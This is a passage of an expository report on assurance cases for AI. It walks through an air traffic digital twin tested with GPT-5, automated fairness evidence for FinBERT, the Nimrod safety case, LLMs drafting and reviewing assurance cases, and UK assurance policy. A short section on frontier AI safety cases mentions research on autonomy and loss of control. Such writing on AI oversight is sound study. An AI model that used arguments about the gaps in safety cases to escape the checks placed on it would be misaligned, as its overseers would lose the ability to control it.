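Keane and colleagues apply the platform in much more detail to a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Turing, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. It was built to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. It covers "en route" traffic, above about 19,500 feet, and also reproduces the exercises that NATS uses in basic training for controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Users can put an AI agent in charge of selected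 sectors while the twin replays real traffic around them.

The goal claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Six context elements define its terms. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches real data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything important is missing or physically implausible. The intended use is to let AI agents try out actions during training and testing.

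The team chose accuracy and fidelity over safety because nobody is using the twin to direct real aircraft. The team also set aside the parts of the European aviation regulator's guidance that deal with ethics. The case is therefore a good test of the argument format, but it provides little evidence of how well the format works for goals such as fairness.

Four strategies divide up the argument:

1. The data pipeline: does the processed data match the real world?
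2. The virtual environment: does the twin represent and replay that data correctly?
3. The trajectory predictor: do predicted flights match the replayed ones?
4. The AI agents: can they exchange information with the twin, and can people assess them in it?

Each strategy depends on the ones before it, which helps the team locate errors. For example, the records sometimes show the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would start descending too early. The team treats this as a data error and uses radar tracks to find out when the pilot actually began to descend. If it only compared final predictions with real flights, it might blame the predictor instead.

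### GPT-5 as a generator of traffic scenarios

The twin can use a large language model to create extra training scenarios, including ones that are rare in real traffic. The virtual environment strategy includes a property claim that this synthetic data is accurate and faithful enough. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the team divides this claim into three narrower ones: that the model follows the user's specifications, that users can control it closely enough, and that its scenarios can resemble real traffic.

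Keane and colleagues trace the claim about specifications to its evidence. They represent a sector as a grid with points 20 nautical miles apart, then ask GPT-5 for a scenario with a given duration and given numbers of aircraft, routes and route intersections. In one test they varied the traffic from 2 to 30 aircraft and kept the other settings fixed, at 12 time steps, seven routes and seven intersections. They averaged the results over 10 synthetic sectors. In further tests they varied each of the other settings in the same way. They also checked that every request had a solution, so that GPT-5 wouldn't fail because a request was impossible.

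The team recorded a pass mark of 100% as an assumption. They justified it on the grounds that a usable generator has to interpret prompts accurately and that a perfect score was achievable. GPT-5 came close on its first attempt and reached 100% on all the measures after the team fed its errors back to it.

This is strong evidence for GPT-5 combined with a program that checks its answers, but weaker evidence for GPT-5 alone. The difference matters for requests that a program can't easily check, such as two aircraft flying in line while a third crosses their path. For these, the team plans to have air traffic controllers rate the results. It also plans to test whether rewording a prompt changes the outcome. Since each language model has its own property claim, the team would have to repeat the tests if it replaced GPT-5.

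### Predicted descents of Boeing 737-800s

The worked example for the trajectory predictor concerns descending Boeing 737-800s. The industry's standard model, Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), makes a single prediction from a given starting point. Real descents vary, partly because controllers don't know an aircraft's exact mass or how quickly its pilot will respond. The twin therefore adds learned corrections to BADA's physics. For example, it models drag D at altitude h as:

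D(h) = μ(h) + Σ αᵢ φᵢ(h)

Here μ is the average drag at that altitude, the curves φᵢ describe typical ways flights deviate from that average, and the weights αᵢ set how much each curve contributes to a particular flight's drag. The twin draws the weights at random from a distribution fitted to past flights of the same aircraft type. Repeated draws produce a range of plausible descents.

To test the range, the team compared it with real flights that it had kept out of the training data. If F(x) is the share of values at or below x, the two measures it used are, in their usual forms:

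Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance = max |F_twin(x) − F_real(x)|

Wasserstein distance = ∫ |F_twin(x) − F_real(x)| dx

The KS distance is the largest gap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the predicted values would have to shift to match the real distribution. The results cover speed and rate of descent separately above and below the transition altitude, where a descending aircraft switches from following a Mach number to following a calibrated airspeed.

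| Quantity | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed, above transition | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Calibrated airspeed, below transition | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, above transition | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, below transition | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

A KS distance of 0.158 means that the two cumulative distributions differ by at most about 16 percentage points. The team set no pass mark, so it is unclear whether this is good enough. Keane and colleagues explain that BADA can't serve as a benchmark because it doesn't produce a distribution. For now, they check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of their own model do better. This can show that the predictor is improving, but not that it is sufficient, as the claim requires. The team might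 be able to set a threshold based on the intended use if they could find out how large an error would change the result of an AI agent's test.

### The AI agents and the state of the case

The fourth strategy has three property claims. The first is that the connection between an agent and the twin carries complete and correct information quickly enough, ideally within one radar update of about six seconds. The second is that people can assess agents against measures that human controllers must also meet. An agent must always keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. On most other measures, such as handing aircraft to the next sector correctly, the team wants agents to match experienced controllers. The third is that agents can explain their plans. The twin's display can show an agent's planned route for an aircraft and circle the other aircraft that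 influenced the decision, so a controller can judge whether they were the relevant ones.

Keane and colleagues assume they can assure the twin separately from each agent, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. An agent and the twin might behave unexpectedly together, and an agent trained on synthetic scenarios could inherit those scenarios' flaws.

They describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet, and they do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They intend to publish the full version on the platform, and they planned a workshop for March 2026 to get comments from regulators and specialists in validating digital twins.

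### Keeping a case up to date

An assurance case can become outdated when the data or the model changes. For example, the airspace team trained its predictor on flights from July to September 2019, and airlines may have changed how they operate since then. Burr and Leslie had called for the case to be a living document, but left teams to update it by hand.

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues propose automating part of this work. In the first stage of their method, people from different disciplines and stakeholder groups agree on the goal and property claims. In the second stage, software collects evidence from documents that developers often produce anyway: data cards (which describe datasets), model cards, and use case cards (which describe who will use a system and for what). Developers record each fairness experiment in a log file, and the software copies the results into the relevant cards.

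They illustrate the method with FinBERT, a language model that classifies the tone of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors can use such signals to decide where to invest, so a model that misreads news from poorer countries could affect investment there. One property claim is that the model's signals are fair and accurate across regions. The team tested FinBERT on Indian financial news, with 8,987 items in each category. Its accuracy was 0.57, against a reported 0.88 on its original test data and about 0.33 for random guessing. Tests of three statistical fairness conditions found no significant difference between groups.

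The team also examined individual errors. In one, FinBERT classified a report of a 97% collapse in new car registrations as positive with complete confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" made no difference, but removing a sentence about 1.68 million new cars changed the classification to negative. The team concluded that this was a reliability problem, not a fairness problem, and flagged it in a risk register for other teams to consider.

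The fall in accuracy counts against the claim about regions, although the two datasets may differ in more than geography. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues record the figure in the model's documentation but don't decide whether the claim should stand. Their software can supply new evidence, but people still have to revise the argument. The method's developers produced this demonstration themselves and didn't compare it with the work of teams that update their cases by hand. The Alan Turing Institute has since archived the code and no longer maintains it.

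Burr is now working on the same problem for systems that run on live data. In May 2026, Digital Catapult announced Project DARTER, an 11-month project, led by the Turing, on the continuous assurance of digital twins in safety-critical settings such as air traffic control. The researchers plan to automate checks on data quality, evaluate models repeatedly, detect when performance drifts, and produce machine-readable evidence. Burr said the project would let operators and regulators see in real time whether a twin was trustworthy.

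Keane and colleagues note that a twin can warn its users when live data arrives late or falls outside the conditions it was built for, but it can check a prediction only after the aircraft has moved. They also note that European and American regulators consider learning in real time incompatible with current certification. A drift detector needs a limit beyond which a claim fails, and the claim about 737-800 descents had no such limit in January 2026.

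## Assurance cases as a tool of AI governance: the argument and the objections

Burr and Leslie proposed ethical assurance partly because they were dissatisfied with the existing tools of AI governance. By 2021, a team could document its data in a datasheet, describe its model in a model card, measure bias with a software toolkit or hire an auditor. Burr and Leslie thought each could be useful, but that together they were disorganised and had little common purpose. A model card might report a triage tool's error rates without anyone explaining why those rates are acceptable. In an assurance case, the team has to attach the model card to a claim and explain how it supports that claim.

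They also thought that many of these methods were used too late, after a team had made its most important choices, and wanted reflection to begin inside the team during planning. This is a fair criticism of how organisations often use audits, but it applies less well to the tools themselves. A team can write a datasheet before it trains anything, and it can leave an assurance case until the last minute.

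Burr and Leslie also complained that engineers who built assurance cases for machine learning had too narrow a set of goals. Ward and Habli, for example, had published a pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for its context, but they framed this as part of showing that the system is safe to operate. Burr and Leslie pointed out that explanations also matter for informed consent and respect for autonomy, so a patient may need one even if it makes the tool no safer. They accepted that Ward and Habli's pattern might serve these wider goals too.

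### Active enquiry and the role of regulators

Burr and Leslie take their account of trust from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that for people to be able to place trust, a society needs ways for them to actively check one another's claims. She admitted that most people find such checking hard. Burr and Leslie call their version "active enquiry", in which a team presents its argument, others question the evidence, the reasoning or the goal itself, and the team responds.

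Active enquiry requires more than transparency. A company that hands over a huge number of documents just before a trial is transparent in a sense, but doesn't help anyone investigate. An assurance case should be easier to question, because a reader who doubts a claim can trace it to its evidence. But intellectual property rights may keep the evidence private, and many readers lack the technical knowledge to assess it. Burr and Leslie suggest that independent auditors examine sensitive evidence and that teams present their cases in layers, including one in plain language. The public would still have to trust the auditors to check the evidence it can't see.

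Burr and Leslie give regulators a supporting role. Regulators could encourage or require activities that produce useful evidence, such as impact assessments, and certification schemes could provide evidence that reviewers already trust. Burr and Leslie also suggest exploring "assurance contracts" for systems that several organisations build together. These would make each organisation legally accountable for the claims in its part of the case.

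Burr and Leslie don't regard ethical assurance itself as a form of compliance, so it is unclear who would reject a bad case. An offshore oil operator has to submit its safety case to a regulator, but a developer with a weak argument for fairness may face no consequences unless a customer, a court or a regulator acts.

### Misuse and the Nimrod safety case

An organisation could use an assurance case to make a harmful project look respectable, which is often called "ethics washing". Burr and Leslie reply that writing out an argument exposes its gaps, so critics can demand improvements or take legal action. They also think that having to document the links between its actions and its justifications throughout the project prevents a team from doing superficial work. They mention that people can misuse almost any tool, but find this answer unsatisfying.

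The point about exposure is persuasive if outsiders can see the case, but on the TEA platform the team decides who may view it. The point about documentation is too strong, and an example in Burr and Leslie's preprint counts against it.

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod MR2, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009 and found it had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and preparing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

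Burr and Leslie attribute part of this failure to the culture of the organisation that produced the case, and think it is too early to give up on the method. They stress that an assurance case is only one part of a wider commitment to reflection and participation. This is plausible, but it limits what the method can do about misuse, since an organisation that wants to cover up a bad project is unlikely to have that commitment. It also makes the method harder to test, because its supporters could credit assurance cases when projects go well and blame the culture when they go badly.

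### Do assurance cases work?

Burr and Leslie concede that the evidence on whether safety cases make projects safer is inconclusive. They cite two explanations from Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. One is that regulators mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there is little data to compare. The other is that industries prepare their cases in very different ways, which makes it hard to tell which features of a case, or of the culture around it, affect the risk.

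A calculation shows how serious the shortage of data is. Suppose that 20 plants without safety cases each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and that safety cases halve this risk at 20 similar plants. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. There is about a 74% chance that neither group has any accidents, in which case the comparison would show no difference between them, even though the safety cases had halved the risk.

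Burr and Leslie expect similar difficulties with ethical assurance, but the shortage of data may matter less for some ethical goals. A hospital can measure a triage tool's missed cases for each group of patients every month, without waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers could therefore ask some teams to build a fairness case and others to use a simpler checklist, then compare the resulting tools. This would be harder for a goal such as respect for autonomy, which has no agreed measure.

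Engineers still worry about safety cases like the Nimrod's. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. They propose basing the case on risk management from a system's early development to its decommissioning. This proposal draws on long engineering experience and is close to Burr and Leslie's emphasis on the whole project, but it doesn't replace a comparison of outcomes.

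### The cost for small organisations

Assurance cases can be very large. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Preparing and maintaining a large case by hand can take months.

Burr and Leslie accept that cost is a valid concern for small businesses and public bodies. They reply that ethical assurance should organise work a team already has to do, such as a data protection impact assessment, and that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. A low-risk project might need only a documented process of reflection. Argument patterns and better-trained auditors should reduce the cost further.

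Proportionality is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether a project is low-risk, and a small team may lack the expertise. Reusing documents also saves less effort than it might seem. The team may already have its test results, but it has to work out what they show, consult the people affected and respond to objections. Burr and Leslie value these parts of the method most, and the effort they require is hard to reduce.

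### Automated writing and review

Language models could reduce the work of producing assurance cases. In 2021, when discussing Google's software for producing model cards, Burr and Leslie feared that automation would detach developers from their own projects and turn assurance into a mechanical process that generates large numbers of documents. They called this "unintelligent accountability", borrowing a phrase from O'Neill.

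Researchers have since automated much more than model cards. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) present an AI agent that writes whole assurance cases. They tested it on a wildfire monitoring system from Catalink, a small company that has to show it complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The agent searched the company's technical documents and wrote 70 cases covering seven of the law's requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) referred to a source document. The company could use the other 49 to find gaps in its records.

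This is useful for a company without compliance staff. But Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that the 86% figure measures whether people can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct or the case is valid. They also trained a small language model to check whether one statement in a case supports another. It was right on 88% of 24 test items taken from an independent auditor's records. Catalink's product owner, a co-author of the paper, examined a sample of the model's judgements and agreed with only 42%.

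The researchers also asked a larger language model to rate the explanations from two such checkers. It gave the weaker checker's explanations about 3.2 out of 5, while the product owner gave them about 2. A company that used one model to write its assurance case and another to approve it could therefore end up with an approved case that experts would reject.

Yu and colleagues had language models review assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to prompt GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most performed relatively well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. However, the models sometimes hallucinated or wrote comments too generic to help a developer, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Newer models have since replaced all four and would probably write better reviews.

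Burr and Leslie want the team to think through its choices as it builds the case, so better models wouldn't fully answer their worry. An agent could write an excellent argument for a fairness measure that nobody on the team had considered. Burr's later work fits better with his earlier warning, because it mostly automates collecting and checking evidence and leaves people to agree on the claims. Language models can also suggest objections to a case, as some tools that Ikhwantri and colleagues review already do. This seems the most promising use, since it gives the team more to think about.

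### Defeasible arguments and Assurance 2.0

An ethical assurance case is defeasible, which Burr and Leslie regard as a strength. A technology's social effects may become clear only once people use it, and they think ignoring this uncertainty would show a lack of humility. An argument that is open to revision also gives stakeholders a reason to take part.

This is a good reason to keep a case open, but it doesn't settle when a case is strong enough to act on. A hospital has to decide whether to switch on the triage tool even if the conversation about fairness never ends.

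Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set a stricter standard. In many assurance cases, the lower claims strongly support the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such steps inductive and want teams to replace them wherever possible with deductive steps, in which the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are.

They give the example of software testing. A team might claim that its testing is sound because it has a sound way of judging the results, followed a sound procedure, and tested the actual software. This follows only if nothing else could have made the testing unsound. The team therefore has to add that as a further claim and find evidence for it, and if it can't, the gap is at least visible.

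The same approach would help with the fairness pattern from Burr's mental health project, which covers four aspects of fairness. A developer who wanted "this product is fair" to follow deductively from these four would have to claim that fairness requires nothing else. An engineer can support a similar claim about testing by searching systematically for other sources of error. Such a search could not settle what fairness requires, because people disagree about the concept itself. Writing the claim down would still show them where they disagree.

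Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The measure is near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a team claims that a diagnostic tool is safe for every group of patients and offers its 98% average accuracy as evidence. If a safe tool had a 90% chance of reaching that accuracy and an unsafe one had an 80% chance, the measure would be only 0.06. If the team instead showed low error rates in each group, and the chances were 90% and 10%, the measure would be 0.8. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high", but the example shows that high accuracy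 is weak evidence of safety when an unsafe tool would probably reach it too.

Their standard for accepting a case, "indefeasibility", doesn't require certainty, so it is closer to Burr and Leslie's view than its name suggests. A team has to search thoroughly for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and deal with each one until no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The team may examine and consciously accept some remaining doubts. The search for defeaters is partly a defence against confirmation bias, a natural risk when people build a case for their own system. The Nimrod team, for example, believed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

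The two views are compatible. A hospital could require a team to answer every known objection before it uses the triage tool, and reopen the case if a new objection appears. Burr and Leslie rely mainly on stakeholders to raise objections, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for them a documented part of the case. The TEA platform could adopt this practice fairly easily. None of the seven elements in its current method is for objections, but users can already comment on a case, and GSN has an extension for recording challenges to an argument.

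### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and governments have also taken up safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. It has planned research on safety cases for models more advanced than today's, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

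Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Much of it concerns the decision to deploy a finished model, and the argument for safety is that tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, by contrast, engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Burr and Leslie's warrant is meant to fill this kind of gap.

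Another difficulty is that developers often can't make a safety claim unequivocally, so they also need to state how confident they are in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to claims such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI safety frameworks with the engineering of aircraft and other critical systems.

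Burr's connection to this debate is slight. In their airspace paper, Burr, Keane and colleagues mention that researchers have extended assurance cases to AI safety, and add that there is no reason in principle to confine them to safety and security. Burr doesn't appear to have published a view on whether safety cases can control catastrophic risks from frontier models. Habli worked on the TEA platform with the Turing, according to The Turing Podcast's *Defining AI safety*, but his criticisms of frontier safety cases are not evidence of Burr's views.

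### Assurance in UK policy

In UK policy, "AI assurance" covers any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so official support for it does not necessarily extend to assurance cases. The clearest official support for assurance cases is in safety. Keane and colleagues note that the Civil Aviation Authority recommends them for establishing and assuring safety requirements.

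The government has shown some interest in Burr's version. Its online portfolio of AI assurance techniques includes the Turing's case study on digital mental health, although the government states that inclusion is not an endorsement. In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an introductory guide to AI assurance that directs readers to the portfolio. These publications help organisations find the method but don't oblige anyone to use it.

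UK policy has since concentrated on building an assurance industry. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. The government is also concerned about the quality of what this market sells, and cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An assurance case could help, because a team would have to justify its choice of measure.

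The UK government considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged the market too immature for either. It chose to start by developing an assurance profession. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund, a framework of the skills that assurance workers need, and a study of what information they need from their clients. None of these actions requires a developer to produce an assurance case. The study could still help Burr's method, because active enquiry is difficult when companies withhold details of their systems. The government notes that firms under audit may be unwilling to share information, for example to protect commercial secrets.

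In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, with an initial term of one year, to carry out much of this plan. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists eight founding members, including BCS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Turing is not on the list, though the consortium also has observers whom BCS doesn't name.

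The consortium's tasks for that year include a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners and recommendations on data standards, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on the code, the skills framework and the information study was under way a year after the roadmap. The consortium could eventually create demand for Burr's method, for example by adding the review of assurance cases to its skills framework, but its published tasks don't include this.

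### Turing Commons and the shortage of skills

The shortage of skills affects Burr's method as much as the wider market. The government reports that assurance companies struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance. Keane and colleagues describe a related problem among researchers, who often have no experience of the formal checks that industry uses and regulators require.

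Burr has addressed this partly through Turing Commons, a website he helped create at the Alan Turing Institute. It offers free courses and guidebooks on responsible research and innovation, public engagement, and AI ethics and governance. These suit a method that depends on everyone in a project being able to discuss its goals, and a small organisation needs only time to use them. The courses are less useful to a hospital that wants to hire an outside reviewer, because they don't certify that a person can judge someone else's case. The consortium's planned register might eventually do that.
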